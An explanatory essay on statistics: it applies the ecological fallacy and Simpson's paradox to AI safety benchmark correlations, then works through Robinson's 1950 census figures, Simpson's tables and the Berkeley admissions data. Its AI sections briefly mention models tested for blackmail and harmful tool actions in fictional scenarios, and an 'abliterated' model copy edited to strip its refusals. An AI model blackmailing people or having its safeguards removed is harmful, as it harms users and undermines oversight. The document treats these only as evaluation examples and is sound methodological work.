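# Ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox in correlations between AI safety proxies and risk

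## Safety proxies, risk and three different correlations

AI developers and their customers seldom directly observe the harm a language model will do, so they run tests instead. Researchers judge a test partly by comparing many models. If the models that score well also misbehave less often, the test seems to be a good guide to risk. Two long-known statistical problems limit what this comparison can show. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. Simpson's paradox occurs when an association holds in every subgroup but vanishes or reverses in the combined data. In AI safety, the "group" is usually a model, and its members are the model's answers, runs or versions.

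Suppose a research team tests twenty models. It records each model's refusal score, which is the percentage of harmful requests in a benchmark that the model declines. It then gives each model access to email, files and other software tools, and records the percentage of trials in which the model takes a harmful action. The models with high refusal scores take few harmful actions. A developer whose model scores 70 reads this and trains the model to refuse more of the benchmark's requests, which raises its score to 85. The developer concludes that the model is now less risky, because models that scored 85 in the study took far fewer harmful actions than models that scored 70.

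The data support the comparison between models at 85 and models at 70. But the developer needs evidence that a model moved from 70 to 85 will come to behave like the models already at 85, and the twenty points provide none, because no model in the study moved. Perhaps the high scorers come from companies that spent heavily on all kinds of safety work, which produced both frequent refusals and careful tool use. Extra refusal training reproduces only the refusals. Harmful actions might still fall if the habit of refusing carries over to tool use, or they might not change. They might even rise, for instance if the developer gets the higher score by letting the model reason for longer, which also makes it better at finishing the harmful tasks it does accept. The correlation over the twenty models is the same in all these cases.

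The example is invented, but developers commonly do something similar. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who compares candidate models on a single safety score. To examine this practice, they ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. Their developer, however, is choosing a model rather than retraining one.

### Proxy, risk outcome and panel

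A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of a risk that is hard to measure. The refusal score is one example. Another is the mean score that HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks, produces for each model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that people commonly read this mean as a measurement of the model's safety. The risk outcome is the harmful behaviour or harm that the proxy is supposed to track. Some studies include both a proxy and a risk outcome. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that call software tools, records behaviour at four levels, of which one measures harmful action and the other three show only how the model used its tools.

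In most studies the risk outcome is itself a test result. Wang and colleagues describe their own outside criteria, which include blackmail in fictional scenarios, as stand-ins for real-world harm. This leaves a second gap, between the test of harmful behaviour and real-world harm, which a correlation between two tests cannot close. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) define risk as safety engineering does, by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They object that benchmark users treat refusal rates as real-world outcomes, and note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. As one correction, they propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. A model that complies with one harmful request in fifty creates much more exposure if users send that kind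 of request daily than if they almost never do.

The panel is the set of models used to compute a correlation. It is worth checking that each data point is a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), for example, contains a protocol for validating proxy tasks, which researchers use in place of dangerous target tasks to estimate how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm. The protocol correlates the added ability on the proxy with the added ability on the target, over many pairs of tasks. A high correlation would therefore be evidence about tasks, but it wouldn't show whether models that help more on the proxy also help more on the target.

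### Covariance, correlation, slope and confounder

Suppose three models have refusal scores of 60, 70 and 80, and harmful-action rates of 12, 6 and 3 per cent. The average score is 70 and the average rate is 7 per cent. The first model's score is 10 points below average and its harmful-action rate is 5 points above average, so the product of its deviations is −50. The products for the other two models are 0 and −40. The covariance is the average of the three products, −30. A negative covariance means that models above average on one quantity tend to be below average on the other. Its size depends on the units, so −30 is hard to interpret on its own.

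Pearson's correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each quantity, which measures how widely its values spread around their average. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches either end only when the points fall exactly on a sloping straight line. For the three models it is −0.98. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks (best, second, third). It is −1 here because the order by harm is exactly the reverse of the order by refusals, even though the points do not quite form a line. Wang and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which suit a question about ranking. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports both kinds for a panel of 14 models.

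The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the proxy (its standard deviation squared). In the example it is −0.45, so a model with one more point of refusal has, on average, a harmful-action rate 0.45 percentage points lower. The slope always has the same sign as the Pearson correlation, but a correlation near −1 can occur with a slope so shallow that the difference in harm is trivial. The slope also makes the developer's mistake easy to make, because "one more point" sounds like a point added to one model, when it is a difference between two separate models.

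A confounder is a third factor that influences both the proxy and the risk outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), people who slept in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache because heavy drinking the night before causes both. Among people who were equally drunk, undressing makes no difference. In a panel of models, the confounder could be the developer's overall spending on safety or the models' general capability. Wang and colleagues adjust for capability with a composite of two knowledge tests, and note that their adjusted figures account only for that composite. The adjusted figures are still comparisons between models.

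### One set of data, three correlations

Suppose the research team now runs each of its twenty models at five settings and measures refusals and harmful actions each time. This produces a hundred data points, and there are three standard ways to correlate them.

The between-model correlation uses one averaged point per model, twenty in all. This is the leaderboard correlation, and most published comparisons of safety benchmarks use it. The within-model correlation uses the five points of a single model. The team therefore gets twenty within-model correlations, which it can report separately or average. The pooled correlation uses all hundred points without regard to which model produced them, so it mixes differences between models with differences within them.

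In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist William S. Robinson distinguished three correlations and related them in one equation. The ecological correlation is computed over the averages of geographic areas, the within-areas correlation over the people inside each area, and the total correlation over everybody. With models in place of areas, these become the between-model, within-model and pooled correlations.

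Medical and psychological researchers face the same choice when they measure a person more than once. *Correlation Coefficients for a Study with Repeated Measures* explains that correlating each person's averages shows only whether the average of one measure is related to the average of another. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that both averaging and naive pooling can produce misleading results when the pattern between people differs from the pattern within them. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, considers a question about "the" correlation of two variables poorly specified unless it names the level. That seems right, but for language models, naming the level is not quite enough.

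### What can vary inside one model

A within-model correlation can be calculated from several kinds of data points, and each kind gives a different correlation. For a person, there is one obvious kind, such as measurements taken on fifty different days.

The unit of analysis may be the prompt, with each prompt as a data point before scores are averaged. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an automated judge scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the scores over all prompts determine a model's harmful-completion and safe-refusal rates. A correlation across prompts can show which requests a model handles badly. But it is uninformative if the proxy is refusal and the outcome is harmful completion in the same answer. The two exclude each other, so the scoring rule produces a negative correlation regardless of how the model behaves.

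The unit may be the repeated run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has every model answer each item in five independent runs. With the prompt held fixed, a correlation across runs reflects only chance variation. It could show, for example, whether the model avoids the harmful action more often in runs where it writes a warning first.

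The unit may be a setting that the user or developer controls, such as how long the model may reason before it answers, or the standing instructions it receives. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same across settings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists some models at more than one setting, and within each listing it correlates predictions of the model's behaviour with its actual behaviour across 7 to 33 test conditions. So few points make any single correlation imprecise. If a model never misbehaved in any condition, the standard deviation of its behaviour was zero, and the correlation was undefined because Pearson's formula would divide by zero. Nine combinations of model and test were excluded for this reason. The best-behaved models are therefore the most likely to be missing from a table of within-model correlations.

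Finally, the unit may be a version of a model. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of training, and outsiders produce altered versions by training the model further or editing its weights. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* includes in its panel of 14 both Google's gemma-2-9b-it and an "abliterated" copy, which has been edited to remove much of its tendency to refuse. The pair contributes to a between-model correlation if the analyst counts them as two models, and to a within-model correlation if the analyst counts them as two versions of one model. This choice is partly up to the analyst, and it can change the result.

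These correlations can differ even in sign. Openly malicious prompts might draw many refusals and few harmful actions from a model, which would make the correlation across prompts negative. The same model might both refuse more and take more harmful actions when it reasons for longer, so the correlation across settings would be positive. The developer in the opening example plans to retrain its model, so it needs evidence across versions of the model, and evidence across prompts would be a poor substitute.

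### Choosing a model, forecasting a model, changing a model

A between-model correlation is the right sort of evidence for a purchaser who wants to compare the risk of several models. Confounders matter little here because the purchaser uses each model unchanged, and whatever made the high scorers safe is still present. Wang and colleagues hold that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score. They test whether one benchmark can stand in for another in ranking models, which is a use of this kind.

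A regulator may instead have a new model's proxy score and want to know how risky the model will be. The correlation from the old panel helps to the extent that the new model resembles the old ones, which is a real restriction because models change so fast. Wang and colleagues checked part of their work by writing down an updated prediction before adding more models to the panel.

The subject here is a separate question, whether intervening to change the proxy in one model changes its risk. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, note that a positive correlation between testosterone and aggression across people is compatible with every possible result of injecting one person with testosterone, including a drop in aggression. They recommend intervening within individuals and measuring what happens. For a language model, this means raising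 the refusal score, keeping everything else as constant as possible, and testing for harmful actions before and after.

Even a within-model correlation is weaker evidence than such an experiment. Across the checkpoints of a training run, refusals and harmful skills may both increase simply because training continues, which would make the amount of training a confounder. The effect of a higher score may also depend on how it was raised. Refusal training, a filter placed in front of the model and longer reasoning could each add fifteen points but have quite different effects on harmful actions.

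### The fallacy and the paradox

Lancaster University's glossary entry *Ecological fallacy* describes the fallacy as a bias or an error of inference that comes from failing to distinguish levels of organisation. In *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, Idrovo (2011) writes that in epidemiology an ecological fallacy is impossible if nobody makes an inference to individuals. Likewise, a team that publishes a correlation over twenty models commits no fallacy, and neither does a purchaser who uses it to choose among them, but a developer who applies it to changes in a single model does.

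Idrovo also requires individual data that contradict the group result to confirm a fallacy. Without them, he would describe only a possible relationship that needs further study. The more usual definition, which applies here, is looser. Under it, the developer's inference is fallacious even if the retrained model turns out to be safer, because the evidence gave no reason to expect that.

Simpson's paradox, by contrast, is a pattern in data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such cases, though surprising, are mathematically unproblematic. The combined and subgroup figures are all correct, and an analyst who plots each model's points separately can see the reversal without drawing a false conclusion from it. The ecological fallacy can also occur without the paradox. If the correlation is strongly negative between models and weakly negative within each one, the sign does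 not change, but a developer who expects the strong correlation within its own model still commits the fallacy.

Writers differ on how closely the ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox are related. Kurz treats the fallacy as something of a special case of the paradox in which each person is a subgroup, while Kievit and colleagues list it among several connected problems. The two are technically distinct because Simpson's paradox compares the pooled relation with the relation within groups, while the ecological fallacy typically starts from group averages. Group averages give the between-group relation, which can differ from the pooled one. "Sign reversal" covers both cases and means that the between-model or pooled relation has the opposite sign to the relation within a model.

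The reverse error is to infer a relation among groups from a relation among individuals, which *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls the atomistic fallacy. A developer makes this error if it finds that longer reasoning makes its own model safer and concludes that models that reason at length are safer than models that do not.

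## Robinson's 1950 result on group and individual correlations

Researchers knew before 1950 that a correlation across places can differ from the correlation across the people who live in them. Robinson cites a 1934 paper by Gehlke and Biehl, who used census tracts, the small districts within a city that the US census defines, and noticed that the correlation coefficient tended to be larger when the areas were larger. Grouping the same residents into larger areas does not change the residents, so a coefficient that grows with the size of the areas cannot simply measure how two characteristics are related in individuals.

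The psychologist E. L. Thorndike made the general point in 1939, in a paper on the mistake of assuming that a correlation found for groups also holds for individuals. He wrote that if poverty and delinquency have a certain correlation across districts, their correlation across persons or families will be different except in very special circumstances. To show this, he invented a city of twelve districts and gave each resident one score for intelligence and another for the number of rooms per person at home.

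Kurz rebuilt the example in *The ecologocal fallacy* (the misspelling is in the title). The correlation between intelligence score and living space is exactly zero within every district, .454 across all residents, and .914 across the twelve district averages. In this city, once you know which district a person lives in, their intelligence score doesn't help predict how much room they have. Someone who saw only the averages might still conclude that intelligent people nearly always have roomier homes.

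### The studies Robinson criticised

By 1950 sociologists had done a good deal of research using area data. Robinson lists more than a dozen examples, including Cowles on climate and tuberculosis, Gosnell on voting in Chicago, Ogburn on how women vote and Shaw on juvenile delinquency. Others dealt with birth rates, school attendance in Texas and felonies in Indianapolis. He thought researchers used area data because correlations between the properties of individuals were not available. For example, because ballots are secret, a researcher can find out how a precinct voted and how many women live there, but not how each woman voted.

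He also held that these researchers were really interested in individual behaviour, not areas, and had substituted group correlations for individual ones without saying so. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, finds this a curious claim for a sociology journal. Émile Durkheim, a founder of the discipline, studied "social facts" that he thought did not depend on individual beliefs or intentions. A sociologist who followed Durkheim might want to know about the areas themselves. This is a fair objection to Robinson's account of his colleagues, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to draw conclusions about individuals.

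### The 1930 census figures

Robinson used 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged ten or over. He correlated illiteracy with race, and separately with foreign birth, across individuals, across the 48 states and across the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | +.203 | +.773 | +.946 |
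| being foreign-born | +.118 | −.526 | −.619 |

For the states and divisions, each data point is an area, defined by the percentage of its people who were Black (or foreign-born) and the percentage who were illiterate. For race, all three correlations are positive, but the division correlation is more than four times the individual one. For foreign birth, the correlation is positive for individuals but negative for states and divisions. Areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more likely than other people to be illiterate.

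The individual correlations come from fourfold tables, which count people by two yes-or-no properties. This is the one for foreign birth, in thousands:

| | Foreign-born | Native-born | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,304 | 2,614 | 3,918 |
| Literate | 11,913 | 81,441 | 93,354 |
| Total | 13,217 | 84,055 | 97,272 |

Illiteracy was 9.9 per cent among the foreign-born (1,304 out of 13,217) and 3.1 per cent among the native-born (2,614 out of 84,055). Some later summaries wrongly describe the immigrants as the more literate group.

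We can turn the table into a correlation by scoring each person 1 for each property they have and 0 for each they lack. The slope from regressing illiteracy on foreign birth is then the difference between the two illiteracy rates, .0676. If a share p of people have a property, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is .343 for foreign birth and .197 for illiteracy. The correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of foreign birth divided by that of illiteracy, or .0676 × .343 / .197 = .118, as Robinson reported. The same calculation for race, with illiteracy rates of 16.3 and 2.7 per cent, gives .202, which differs from his figure only in the last digit.

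The foreign-born were three times as likely to be illiterate as the native-born, but nine in ten of them could read. Foreign birth was therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular person was illiterate, which is why the correlation was only .118.

### Why the sign changed

Robinson did not say why the correlation for foreign birth reversed. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled where there was work, mostly in parts of the country where the native-born population was well schooled, and few settled in the South, where illiteracy was high.

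His tables support part of this. He printed separate counts for the New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific divisions, which together had an illiteracy rate of 2.7 per cent. Subtracting those counts from the national totals gives a rate of 5.8 per cent for the other five divisions, which include the whole South. About four-fifths of the Black population lived in those five divisions, and the Southern states had long denied Black children equal schooling.

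R Documentation's *illiteracy30* describes state census counts that also divide the white population by parentage. Nationally, 1.8 per cent of native-born whites with native parents were illiterate, compared with only 0.6 per cent of native-born whites with foreign or mixed parentage. States with many immigrants would also tend to have many of their children, who were the most literate group. The immigrants themselves were no more literate in states where they were numerous. The correlation between the foreign-born share of a state's population and the illiteracy rate of its foreign-born residents was slightly positive, at about .19.

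Immigrants raised the illiteracy rate wherever they lived, but they mostly lived in places where it was low. In the terms used for safety tests, region was a confounder because it influenced both the number of immigrants and the literacy of everyone else.

### Why area percentages do not settle the matter

In the census data, New England had 6,702,000 people, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These counts are marginal totals, the sums at the edges of a fourfold table. They put New England on the scatter plot at 1.1 per cent Black and 3.6 per cent illiterate. An ecological correlation uses only these two percentages and, if the analyst weights the areas, New England's population.

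The individual correlation also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate. The census counted about 4,000, which gives a correlation of roughly .01. With the same marginal totals, the number could have been anything from zero, which would give a correlation of −.02, to 76,000, which would give +.55. New England would have stayed at the same point on the scatter plot in every case.

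The same is true of every other area. The national fourfold table is the sum of the tables for the areas, so one ecological correlation is compatible with many different individual correlations. Robinson concluded that the two need not correspond.

### The equation that connects the three correlations

The three correlations are still related, because total covariance splits into two parts. Take any person in any area. The person's distance from the national average of X is the distance from the area's average plus the area's distance from the national average:

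X − X̄ = (X − X̄ₐ) + (X̄ₐ − X̄)

Here X̄ is the average over everybody and X̄ₐ is the average in the person's own area. The same holds for Y. Multiply the two expressions and average the product over all persons. This gives four terms, but two of them multiply a distance within an area by a distance between areas. Those two vanish, because the distances from an area's own average add up to zero inside that area. What remains is

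total covariance = within-area covariance + between-area covariance.

The within-area part is the average product of people's deviations from their own area's averages. The between-area part is the covariance of the area averages, weighted by population. Variance splits the same way because it is the covariance of a quantity with itself.

The correlation ratio, η, measures how strongly a quantity clusters by area. Its square is the share of total variance that lies between areas. If σX is the standard deviation of X over everybody, then the area averages have a standard deviation of ηX·σX, and the distances within areas have one of √(1 − ηX²)·σX. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Substituting this into each part and dividing everything by σX·σY gives

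r = ηX·ηY·r_between + √(1 − ηX²)·√(1 − ηY²)·r_within

where r is the total correlation over all persons. Thorndike's city is an easy check. From the district tables in *The ecologocal fallacy*, η² works out at .435 for intelligence and .573 for rooms, so ηX·ηY is .499. The correlation of the district averages is .910 if each district counts by its population (the .914 above counts all districts equally). The within-district correlation is zero, so the second term drops out, and .499 × .910 gives the total correlation of .454.

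Robinson printed the equation with the ecological correlation on the left:

r_between = r / (ηX·ηY) − [√(1 − ηX²)·√(1 − ηY²) / (ηX·ηY)]·r_within

This is the same identity after moving the within-area term to the other side and dividing by ηX·ηY. Robinson left out the derivation to save space and offered to mail it to any reader who sent a stamped envelope.

The correlation ratios help to explain why ecological correlations can be so high. Nationally, about 4 per cent of people were illiterate, so the variance of illiteracy over individuals was .0387. If the rates in the nine divisions had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, their variance would be .0009 and η² would be only about .02. The correlation of .946 over the divisions would then concern only about 2 per cent of the variance in illiteracy, and the other 98 per cent would be among people within the same division.

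### A flaw in Robinson's definition

The identity requires the pooled within-area correlation, which comes from adding up the covariances and variances inside all the areas and then dividing. Robinson described the within-areas correlation slightly differently, as an average of the correlations in the separate areas, weighted by population.

Suppose two areas have equal populations. In the first, X and Y each have a variance of 9 and their correlation is .8, so their covariance is 7.2. In the second, both variances are 1 and the correlation is zero. Robinson's average of the two correlations is .4. The pooled correlation is 7.2 / (9 + 1) = .72, which is higher because the first area contributes most of the variation. The identity holds only if the pooled correlation is used.

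The two definitions agree if X has the same standard deviation in every area, and so does Y. But for a yes-or-no property such as literacy, the standard deviation depends on the percentage of people who have it. These percentages must differ between areas for an ecological correlation to exist, so the standard deviations will nearly always differ too. The equation is therefore correct with the pooled correlation, but generally not with the average that Robinson defined.

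### When the two correlations are equal

Robinson next asked when an ecological correlation would equal the individual one. Setting r_between equal to r in the identity gives

r_within = k·r, where k = (1 − ηX·ηY) / [√(1 − ηX²)·√(1 − ηY²)]

k is at least 1, because (1 − ηX·ηY)² equals (1 − ηX²)(1 − ηY²) + (ηX − ηY)². For a positive r, the ecological and individual correlations can therefore be equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as large as the correlation over everybody. Robinson argued that this doesn't happen, because all available evidence showed that correlations are no larger in relatively homogeneous subgroups than in the whole population. He used the same premise to explain why published ecological correlations were usually larger than individual ones.

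He gave no data for this premise, and his own second example contradicts it. For foreign birth, the total correlation was +.118 and the correlation over divisions was negative. The first term of the identity is then negative, so the second term must be greater than .118, and the pooled correlation within divisions must be greater still. This makes sense because immigrants settled mostly outside the South. High illiteracy among native-born Southerners narrowed the illiteracy gap between immigrants and natives nationally, but could narrow it much less within a single division.

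Robinson's main conclusion, that ecological correlations "cannot" validly substitute for individual ones, does not need the premise. The two correlations are equal only if r_within takes one exact value, and nothing about how people are distributed across areas makes it take that value. His conclusion rules out only direct substitution. Later statisticians looked for assumptions under which area data could still inform claims about individuals.

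### Why larger areas give larger correlations

The identity also bears on Gehlke and Biehl's observation. Merging small areas into larger ones leaves the total correlation unchanged but makes the areas more mixed, which, according to Robinson, raises the within-area correlation and so lowers the ecological one. Merging also lowers the correlation ratios, because some of the differences between areas become differences within them, and this raises the ecological correlation. Robinson judged the effect of the lower correlation ratios to be considerably stronger.

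Suppose the total correlation is .20 and, with small areas, η² is .10 for both quantities and the within-area correlation is .15. The ecological correlation is then (.20 − .90 × .15) / .10 = .65. Suppose merging the areas lowers η² to .05 for both quantities and raises the within-area correlation to .163. The ecological correlation rises to (.20 − .95 × .163) / .05 = .90. The change in the within-area correlation alone would have lowered it to .53.

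The algebra does not guarantee an increase, because the result depends on which areas the analyst merges. Neighbouring areas often share a regional pattern, such as poor schooling. Averaging over them keeps that pattern and removes much of what is peculiar to each area, so the averages correlate more strongly. If the analyst merged areas at random, the regional pattern would average out too, and on the whole the correlation would hardly change.

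The number of people in an area matters for another reason, which is chance. Lupia and McCue derived a formula for this in a 1990 paper on voting, and one of them sets it out in a comment under Gelman's *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011). Suppose a share p₁ of one group and a share p₂ of another support a candidate. Over voting districts, the correlation between the size of the first group and the candidate's votes is

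(p₁ − p₂) / √[(p₁ − p₂)² + Var(u) / Var(x₁)]

where x₁ is the number of voters in the first group and u is the part of the vote that the two shares do not account for. If voters decide independently, Var(u) grows in proportion to the number of voters in a district, but Var(x₁) grows with its square. The fraction under the root therefore shrinks as districts get larger, and the correlation approaches 1 however small the difference between the groups.

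For example, suppose support is 55 per cent in one group and 45 per cent in the other. Suppose also that the groups are equally large overall, and that the first group's share of a district varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correlation is about .10 over individual voters, .49 over districts of 200 voters, and .97 over districts of 10,000, although the voters behave the same way in all three cases. Lupia and McCue concluded that above 200 voters per district the correlation will almost always exceed p₁ − p₂.

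### The 2011 correction and the name

Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian (2011), in *Robinson's Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, a mistake that went unnoticed for sixty years. The corrected correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across states is about −.46 instead of −.526. Starmans describes the errors in Robinson's paper as small, and with this one corrected the sign still reverses, since the correlation across individuals is positive.

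Robinson's paper does not use the phrase "ecological fallacy". As far as Kurz can tell, the sociologist Hanan Selvin used it first, in *Durkheim's Suicide and Problems of Empirical Research* (1958), and Hubert and Wainer, whom Gelman quotes, also credit him with the name. Research in the tradition of Durkheim's work on suicide illustrates the problem. It found higher suicide rates in mainly Protestant localities than in mainly Catholic ones. The additional deaths could have been among Catholics living in the Protestant localities, so the difference alone does not show that Protestants were more likely to kill themselves.

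## Simpson's paradox and the choice between combined and separate figures

The sociologists Robinson criticised had area percentages but no records of individuals. Simpson's paradox can arise even when an analyst has every individual record. Analysing the records together gives an answer that conflicts with the one from analysing them in subgroups, and someone has to decide which answer to act on.

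### From Pearson to Blyth

Pearson, Lee and Bramley-Moore described an effect of this sort in 1899, in a study of inherited fertility in people and racehorses, and the statistician Udny Yule discussed it in 1903. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names after Yule, two attributes, such as sleeping in one's clothes and having a headache, are associated in the combined data but not in any subgroup.

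In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) credits Cohen and Nagel's 1934 logic textbook with the first example in which an association actually changed sign. Edward Simpson published his paper in 1951, and Colin Blyth named the paradox after him in 1972.

### Simpson's table and its two stories

Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, argued against a rule that other statisticians had published. Suppose an investigator sorts patients by treatment, survival and sex. If the association between treatment and survival is equally strong in men and women, the rule allows the investigator to add the two tables together and test the total. Simpson invented an example with 52 cases to show that the rule is wrong.

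| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 7 survived (57%) | 8 of 13 survived (62%) |
| Women | 2 of 5 survived (40%) | 12 of 27 survived (44%) |
| All | 6 of 12 survived (50%) | 20 of 40 survived (50%) |

Simpson measured association by odds. Treated men had 8 survivors to 5 deaths, or 1.6 survivors per death, and untreated men had 4 to 3, or 1.33. The ratio of these odds is 1.2. It is also 1.2 for women, so the rule's condition holds exactly. But in the combined table the ratio is 1, which means there is no association.

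In Simpson's own table, the association disappears rather than reverses when the figures for men and women are combined, although people now mostly use his name for reversals. He thought the separate figures were the sensible ones in this case, because nobody could call a treatment worthless if it helps both men and women.

Earlier in the paper, he had used the same numbers for a pack of cards. An investigator wants to know whether court cards (kings, queens and knaves) are more often of one colour than plain cards are. A baby has dirtied some of the cards, so the investigator also records whether each card is dirty. In the table, dirty cards take the place of the men, clean cards the women, plain cards the treated patients, and red cards the survivors. Plain cards are more often red than court cards among both the dirty and the clean cards. In the whole pack, half the court cards and half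 the plain cards are red, as in any pack. The combined figures are obviously the sensible ones to use for the cards.

Simpson did not explain how to tell the two situations apart, but he proved when combining two subgroups with the same odds ratio leaves that ratio unchanged. In the medical version, sex must be unrelated to survival among both the treated and the untreated, or unrelated to treatment among both the survivors and the dead. His table meets neither condition.

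### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known real example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44 per cent of its 8,442 male applicants for graduate study in autumn 1973 and about 35 per cent of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that 277 more women would have got in if both sexes had had the same chance.

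Individual departments made most of these decisions, so the three researchers looked for the departments responsible. They could compare admissions of men and women in 85 departments. Four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a combined shortfall of 64 men. The departmental results did not seem to explain the shortfall of 277 women in the combined figures.

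The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2 per cent of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and his colleagues therefore recalculated the expected number of women admitted by multiplying each department's number of female applicants by its overall admission rate. The total came to 1,433, but the departments had admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. For the four previous years, the same calculation gave differences small enough to be due to chance.

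Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
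| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Strictly, this is not a case of Simpson's paradox, because women did slightly worse than men in departments C and E, and the paradox requires the difference to have the same direction in every subgroup. Kievit and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simplified version of the Berkeley figures, with only two faculties and women doing better in both.

Bickel and his co-authors assumed in their calculation that the men and women who apply to a field are equally well qualified. A total can also hide bias, because one department's unfairness to women can cancel another's unfairness to men. The researchers thought women were disadvantaged before they applied, by an upbringing and schooling that steered them away from mathematics and towards crowded fields. According to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), the lawsuit against the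 university that many retellings mention never happened.

### Reversal needs different weights

A combined rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates. In the six Berkeley departments, 51 per cent of the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to A or B, which admitted more than 60 per cent of their applicants. The men's combined admission rate of 45 per cent therefore comes mostly from departments that were easy to get into, and the women's 30 per cent mostly from harder ones.

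In general, suppose the treated patients in subgroup i recover at rate pᵢ and make up a share wᵢ of all treated patients. Let qᵢ and vᵢ be the same quantities for the untreated. The combined rates are Σwᵢpᵢ and Σvᵢqᵢ, and we can write the difference between them as

Σwᵢpᵢ − Σvᵢqᵢ = Σwᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) + Σ(wᵢ − vᵢ)qᵢ

The first sum averages the differences inside the subgroups, so it is positive if treatment is better in every subgroup. The second sum depends only on how the two groups differ in composition. If the weights are equal, the second sum is zero and the combined difference must have the same sign as the subgroup differences, so a reversal requires the two groups to have different weights.

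In Simpson's medical table, men are 32.5 per cent of the treated but 58.3 per cent of the untreated. The first sum is 4.4 percentage points in favour of treatment. The second is −4.4, which cancels the first exactly, because men survive more often and make up a smaller share of the treated group.

One way to remove the second sum is to give both groups the same weights. Freedman and colleagues do this for Berkeley, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, and get an admission rate of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Nearly all of women's four-point advantage comes from one of the six departments, department A, to which only 108 women applied.

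A reversal requires both different weights and large enough differences in rates between subgroups. If the treated do better in their worst subgroup than the untreated do in their best, no choice of weights can reverse the result, because an average lies between its lowest and highest components. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that if the ranges of subgroup rates for the treated and untreated overlap, some set of subgroup sizes will produce a reversal.

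The same arithmetic applies to averages of any quantity. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the average number of children per family in Canada in the 1970s. French-speaking families were larger than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). Over the whole country they were smaller (1.85 against 1.95), because 85 per cent of French-speaking families, but only 6 per cent of English-speaking ones, lived in Quebec, where families were smaller.

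With equal weights, combining subgroups can't reverse the direction of an association they share, but it can change the size of that association as measured by an odds ratio. Suppose a treatment raises recovery from 50 to 90 per cent in one subgroup and from 10 to 50 per cent in another of equal size. The odds ratio is 9 in both. In the combined figures, recovery rises from 30 to 70 per cent and the odds ratio is 5.4. The difference in recovery rates is 40 percentage points in each subgroup and in the combined figures.

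### Lindley and Novick's two stories

Pearl gives an example with a full reversal, for a drug and 80 patients:

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 recovered (60%) | 7 of 10 recovered (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 recovered (20%) | 9 of 30 recovered (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |

A doctor who followed the figures naively would withhold the drug from any patient known to be a man or known to be a woman, but would give it to a patient of unknown sex. Melvin Novick called that conclusion ridiculous. He and Dennis Lindley discussed the problem in a 1981 paper that Pearl considers an important advance.

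Lindley and Novick showed that the right choice can change while the data stay the same. In their second example, they replaced the drug with a variety of plant, recovery with a good yield, and sex with the plant's height. A grower who wants a high yield should use the combined figures, because the variety affects how tall the plant grows, and the extra height comes with choosing that variety. An investigator who picked the wrong table could not discover the mistake with a statistical test, because the numbers are identical in both examples.

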